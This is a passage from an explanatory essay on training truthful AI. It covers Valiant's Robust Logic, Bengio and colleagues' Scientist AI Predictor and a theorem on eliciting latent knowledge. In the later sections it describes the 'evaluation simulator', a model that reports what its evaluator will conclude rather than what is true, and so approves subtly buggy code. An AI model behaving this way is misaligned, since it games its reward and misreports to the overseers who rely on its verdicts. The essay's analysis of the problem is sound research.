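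One assumption is that the model's answers don't change during the reasoning. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the program stores the first answer for each fact and reuses it, which means any error in that answer is kept too. Two wordings of the same fact could still get conflicting values if the program treats them as separate facts.

Soundness here guarantees only that the logic adds no errors of its own. The truth of a conclusion still depends on whether the model is right about the basic facts, and the theorem would hold even if a coin toss supplied the answers. The experiments therefore test the model's verdicts on single question-and-answer pairs, with 400 pairs from each of two benchmarks.

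### Approximate rules learned from text

In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposes bringing logic into a model's training data. He argues that machine learning theory justifies trusting a model to write fluently, but not trusting what it writes. His proposal builds on Robust Logic, his earlier system for reasoning with rules that are only approximately right because a computer has learned them.

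His example is a text in which Bob insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. A separate program analyzes the text and adds tokens that make these relationships explicit:

| Name | Added tokens |
|---|---|
| Bob | insulter |
| Joe | insulted, liked |
| Sue | liker |

The model then learns to predict these tokens along with ordinary words. A rule such as "if x insulted someone whom z likes, z will take revenge on x" becomes a search for a pattern of four tokens attached to three names. Valiant shows that a computer can learn rules of this kind in polynomial time.

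Robust Logic also limits how fast errors build up when a system combines rules. If each of two rules is right at least 90% of the time, both are right at least 80% of the time. In general, a chain of k rules that each have an error rate of at most ε is right with a probability of at least

1 − kε

For ten rules with 10% error each, this is zero, so long arguments have no guarantee unless each rule is very accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the system applies the rules to the same kinds of cases it learned them from.

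The proposal also depends on the analyzing program, which has to work out, for instance, whether "he" refers to Joe. Even if the program is always right, this recoding loses some information, as Valiant acknowledges. Suppose the text adds that Ann likes Tom. Ann now has the token "liker", and Joe still has "liked", so the pattern also fits Ann, and the rule wrongly predicts that she will avenge Joe. Valiant describes his design as a heuristic version of Robust Logic, so the guarantee for the full logic doesn't automatically apply to it.

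The accuracy guarantee also covers only the world as the training texts describe it, including any false beliefs they share.

### Claims without an exact checker

These methods suit mathematics unusually well because mathematicians agree on the axioms and a formal statement can contain everything that matters. Most claims about history, medicine or politics lack both advantages, so they have no exact checker. Even in the vault problem, a solver with a perfect translation can work out only what follows if the green lamp is on, and someone still has to check whether it is.

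## A design that infers truth from what people say

Where no exact checker exists, a model has to learn most of what it knows from what people have written. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn from that text without imitating it. Their design, the Scientist AI Predictor, would treat a text as evidence that somebody made a claim and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Most of the authors work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

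The main motive for this design is safety. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points out that models learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so they pick up those goals too. He hopes that a model trained to explain the text would not. Training a model this way could also stop it from repeating its sources' mistakes.

### Separating claims from facts

The Predictor handles only statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is not one of these, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is. Before training, software would rewrite every source into statements of this kind, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. It produces two kinds of record:

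- A communication act records that a particular author said something, and where and when.
- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.

The design would turn nearly all ordinary text into communication acts, which are records that someone said something. For example, one record would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. Such records also don't require taking a side on disputed questions, since people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that someone said it is.

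Whenever a record has the form "A said X", the system must also consider the statement "X is true". Nobody has observed whether X is true, so its truth is a latent variable whose probability the Predictor must estimate. A user could then ask separately how likely people are to say X and how likely X is to be true. The small models of Ravfogel and colleagues had to learn such a variable on their own, whereas here the designers would build the distinction into the data.

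### How much a report should count

Bengio and colleagues give no formula for source reliability, but Bayes' rule supplies one. Suppose the Predictor starts by giving "the bridge is closed" a probability of 0.3. A newspaper, the Herald, would report a closure with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. After the Herald reports a closure,

P(closed | report) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

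The effect of a second report depends on where it came from:

| Second report of a closure | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|
| From an equally reliable paper with its own reporter | 0.87 |
| Copied from the Herald | 0.63 |
| Equally likely to be independent or copied | 0.72 |
| From an independent source that is usually wrong (0.2 if closed, 0.8 if open) | 0.30 |

When a second newspaper copies a story that a bridge is closed, the copy adds no evidence, because the newspaper would have printed it whether or not the bridge was closed. But each copy in a text predictor's training data makes the predictor more likely to write that the bridge is closed.

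The Predictor would have to learn figures like 0.8 and 0.2 itself. Each record keeps its author, venue and date so that the system can weight sources by their reliability. This should work well if, say, traffic sensors show which of the Herald's earlier stories were right. Without such measurements, the system has to judge sources mainly by whether they agree, and sources that copy one another will agree even when they are wrong.

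### Training toward the posterior

The calculation for the bridge turned a prior probability into a posterior one, meaning the probability after taking the evidence into account. The Predictor's target is the posterior for every statement at once,

Pₙ( · ) = P₀( · | Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior. The prior covers possible causal models, which are programs that describe how some events bring about others, and it gives exponentially less probability to longer programs. A causal model might specify, for instance, that closures lead to news stories and late buses.

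Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty J that singles out this posterior:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Predictor Q that differs from Pₙ

They don't provide such a penalty. Computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible, so developers couldn't compare the Predictor's answers with it. Developers would need a penalty they can calculate from the records and from how consistent the Predictor's answers are with one another.

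A standard latent-variable calculation shows how training on a record can change an estimate of something nobody observed. In the bridge example, the Predictor assigns the Herald's report a probability of 0.38 before seeing it, so the penalty is −log 0.38, or 0.97. If it had assigned a closure a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the report's probability would have been 0.44 and the penalty 0.82. Training on the report therefore raises the estimated probability that the bridge is closed, though the dataset has no record of the bridge itself.

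The other part of the penalty would punish incoherence. Here the design relies on a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes a few latent statements that might help answer a question. If the question is whether the number 9 bus will be late, the Explainer might propose "the bridge is closed". The Predictor then judges that statement and how much it matters. If it gives a closure 0.63, and a late bus 0.9 with the bridge closed and 0.2 with it open, the combined answer is

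0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

If the Predictor had answered 0.40 when asked directly, the two answers would conflict, and training would bring them closer together. Potash measured this kind of conflict in current models.

With many latent statements, no computer could add up every combination of truth values. The system would instead sample truth values from the Predictor's own probabilities, compute an answer for each sample and average the results. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast, intuitive thinking and the averaged one to slow, deliberate thinking. A person can also inspect the proposed statements as an explanation. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, but if it never proposes that the Herald copied its story from a rumor, the Predictor may never take that possibility into account.

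Developers would also have to balance the two parts of the penalty. Otherwise the Predictor might give everything a probability of about 0.5, as some of Dragonevskiy's models did. In principle, the first part of the penalty should prevent this, because such a Predictor would explain the records badly.

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of some specified harm above a chosen limit. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training penalty, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because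 serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet give a figure for any real system.

### Recovering next-token prediction

A system that learned only about facts would be of little use for writing or translation. Bengio and colleagues claim that an accurate Predictor would keep all of a language model's predictive ability, because next-token prediction is a special case of judging how likely statements are to be true. Suppose a blog post begins "People use only ten percent of their". The statement "the author's next word is 'brains'" is true if the real continuation starts with that word. A language model outputs the probabilities of all such statements, one for each possible next token. The Predictor might give the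 statement about the next word a probability of 0.95, while giving 0.01 to the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains.

The argument works only if rewriting the sources adds information without removing any. If the software paraphrased an author or cut a joke, the Predictor couldn't recover the original wording. Even if nothing is lost, the Predictor might be slow to deliver this information, since it would need a separate query for each candidate token. Bengio and colleagues also claim that the design could match language models with the same data and computing power. They present this as a requirement for any future implementation and have not tested it. Their claim seems optimistic, because the Predictor would have to learn everything a language model learns about how people write and also estimate which of people's statements are true.

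### A falsehood that everyone repeats

The design depends on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that, with enough data, the most probable causal models of the records will usually give a central role to facts about the world. They reason that facts generally cause beliefs, and beliefs cause statements. For example, a bridge closure can explain two news stories, an online complaint and a late bus, while a model without that fact has to explain each of them separately.

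This should work for the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. If most of the brain were idle, injuries to most parts of it would do no harm, and medical records would show that. The Predictor would have to account for both the popular claim and those records, and the simplest explanation is that people are repeating a myth.

The old count of 48 human chromosomes is a harder test. Suppose ten textbooks give that number and the figures from the bridge example apply, with a prior of 0.3. Then suppose a laboratory recounts with a better method and gets 46, a result 19 times as likely if 48 is wrong as if it is right.

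| How the Predictor treats the textbooks | Probability of 48 before the new count | After the new count |
|---|---|---|
| As ten independent sources | 0.999998 | 0.99996 |
| As ten copies of one source | 0.63 | 0.08 |

A Predictor that missed the copying would reject the new measurement. The preference for compact explanations makes this mistake more likely, because "humans have 48 chromosomes" is a short explanation of what all ten textbooks say. "Someone miscounted and the others repeated it" is longer, so it has a lower prior probability. But ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so perfect agreement is some evidence of copying. Citations and dates would provide further evidence.

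Both explanations are about facts, since a miscount is an event in the world. The Predictor could therefore choose the wrong explanation even if the assumption of Bengio and colleagues is correct. Before the new count, even a perfect calculation would have favored 48. The researchers accept this. By "honest" they mean that the answers follow from the prior and the data and serve no other purpose, and they note that the posterior can be mistaken when the data are insufficient. If the system detects the copying, the design gives a shared falsehood less weight than a text predictor would, but only contrary evidence can overturn the falsehood.

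### What "X is true" would mean

So far the example has taken for granted that the Predictor's variable "the bridge is closed" is about the bridge. Nothing in the reports guarantees this. Consider a Predictor that gives a closure 0.7 instead of 0.3 and treats the Herald as usually wrong, reporting a closure with probability 0.2 if the bridge is closed and 0.8 if it is open. It expects the report with probability

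0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

which is the same as before. Its "closed" behaves like the first Predictor's "open". If it reverses the reliability of every other newspaper too, no number of reports will tell the two Predictors apart. A traffic camera would, and so would a prior that expects most newspapers to be right.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee that a variable written as a fact has its intended meaning, so they list adequate meaning as an assumption. They support this assumption by arguing that the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, contradictions, measurements and the statements of many authors. A variable with some hidden meaning would fit this evidence less well or need a longer description. They also require the Predictor to be less certain when a statement is ambiguous.

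These constraints would rule out the reversed Predictor, but they might not rule out a subtler alternative in which "X is true" means "careful authors would accept X". A claim would keep the same value under this reading when paraphrased or translated, and careful authors mostly accept what follows from their own claims. Herrmann and Levinstein raised the same difficulty with "most Westerners believe this". The two meanings differ only where measurements, computations or proofs contradict careful authors, and few such checks exist for most historical and political claims. Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors showed that compression does not reliably favor truth either.

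Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this assumption by asking the Predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, checking that its answers stay the same under translation and rewording, and trying topics on which the training data contain almost no factual observations. The last test is the most useful because it requires the Predictor to generalize the meaning of factual statements from subjects where it has measurements to subjects where it has only reports.

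### What exists so far

The paper lists only requirements for the rewriting step and gives no algorithm. Software for this step would have to recognize sarcasm and nested quotations, and work out what "he" refers to. It would also have to decide what counts as an observation. In the earlier example of a thermometer on a sunlit wall, it could safely record "the thermometer read 31 degrees" as a fact, but not "the air was at 31 degrees".

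Mistakes of this second kind are especially serious because the posterior gives every factual observation a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. If someone in 1950 had entered the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes as a verified fact, the Predictor could never have corrected it. Bengio and colleagues want software to treat anything doubtful as a communication act, and they suggest quality checks to catch the rare errors that remain. But one of their examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion drawn from many observations and a good deal of theory. That conclusion is true, but a rule that admits it could also admit other scientific conclusions that later turn out to be wrong.

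They also don't plan to start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch. But they suggest that fine-tuning a language model on rewritten data could provide early evidence about the approach.

As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor and no results from one. Its entries included a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and a study of whether language models notice when researchers disturb their activations. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it called essential for "training and evaluating core components" at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm.

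*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a more modest system that already applies part of the idea to existing models. It adds a layer that changes how a model expresses its claims, whereas the Predictor would change how a model learns them. The layer checks each claim before the model expresses it, tags the claim with its source, and scores confidence by at least two methods, using the lowest score. If the methods give 0.9 and 0.6, the claim counts as 0.6, which is below the 0.75 needed to state it confidently. Both methods consult the same underlying model, so they can share its mistakes.

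### Truthful answers and honest answers

Even a system with accurate beliefs might not report them. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

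They begin by separating two properties. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

P_system(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_system(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other value ŷ

A soccer referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call, and is then honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

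Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the system's observations can settle the question and the system is capable enough to use them. Rewarding true answers might therefore train honesty, but it requires someone to decide which answers are true.

Suppose an engineer reviews pieces of code, and a model earns a reward when its verdict matches the engineer's. Two policies would do well:

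- Report whether the code is correct.
- Report what the engineer will conclude.

The policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards on code that the engineer judges correctly. They differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, because the second policy then reports that the code is fine. Friedl and colleagues call a system with the second policy an evaluation simulator.

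The impossibility theorem has three conditions. First, the reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Third, for all the developers know, the training method could produce any of the systems that perform equally well in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

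If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is worse. When an engineer always approves a certain kind of bug, a model gets no reward for the honest verdict on it and full reward for the wrong one, so every system that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer is wrong on a random 10% of cases, a model that knows the right answer is still rewarded 90% of the time for giving it, and only 10% of the time for giving the opposite.

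The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed but gives no estimate of how often training would fail. The result follows mostly from the condition of indifference, because a method that could produce either system can't guarantee one of them. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, though nobody has shown that they favor honest ones. The theorem covers only training that depends on a system's behavior, so a method that also used its activations might avoid the result. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

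### Whether the Predictor escapes the theorem

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem as "not fully resolved" in their design. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

The Predictor avoids the simplest version of the failure. No engineer or rater grades its answers, so it has no evaluator to simulate. Its training data record that an author made a claim, and that record stays accurate when the author is wrong. A Predictor that reported what authors believe instead of what is probably true would also incur the required penalty J, which is zero only for the exact posterior, including the posterior for latent statements.

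But so far J is only a requirement. Any penalty that developers could compute would depend on the records and on the Predictor's answers. A Predictor that answers "would careful authors accept X?" might fit both as well as one that answers "is X true?" The factual observations would then have the same role as the engineer's correct verdicts. The two Predictors would agree wherever there are measurements, and training would not determine which of them answers the questions that nobody has measured.

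A preference for simpler models might not determine what "X is true" refers to either. To explain the records, the Predictor has to represent both the world and what authors believe about it. The model contains both representations whichever one the phrase refers to, so choosing the right one may not make the model any shorter. Bengio and colleagues could reply that the same phrase also appears in the factual observations, where it does refer to the world, and that giving it a single meaning throughout is simplest. That is plausible, and an experiment could test it by withholding the measurements for one subject during training, then comparing the Predictor's answers on that subject with the measurements.

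Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor's internal states could also contain beliefs that the Explainer can't put into words. They argue that this need not be dangerous, because causing serious harm would require a long series of coordinated wrong answers, which training would be very unlikely to produce by accident. That argument doesn't address a single wrong answer to a question nobody can check, even if the network's activations contain the right answer.
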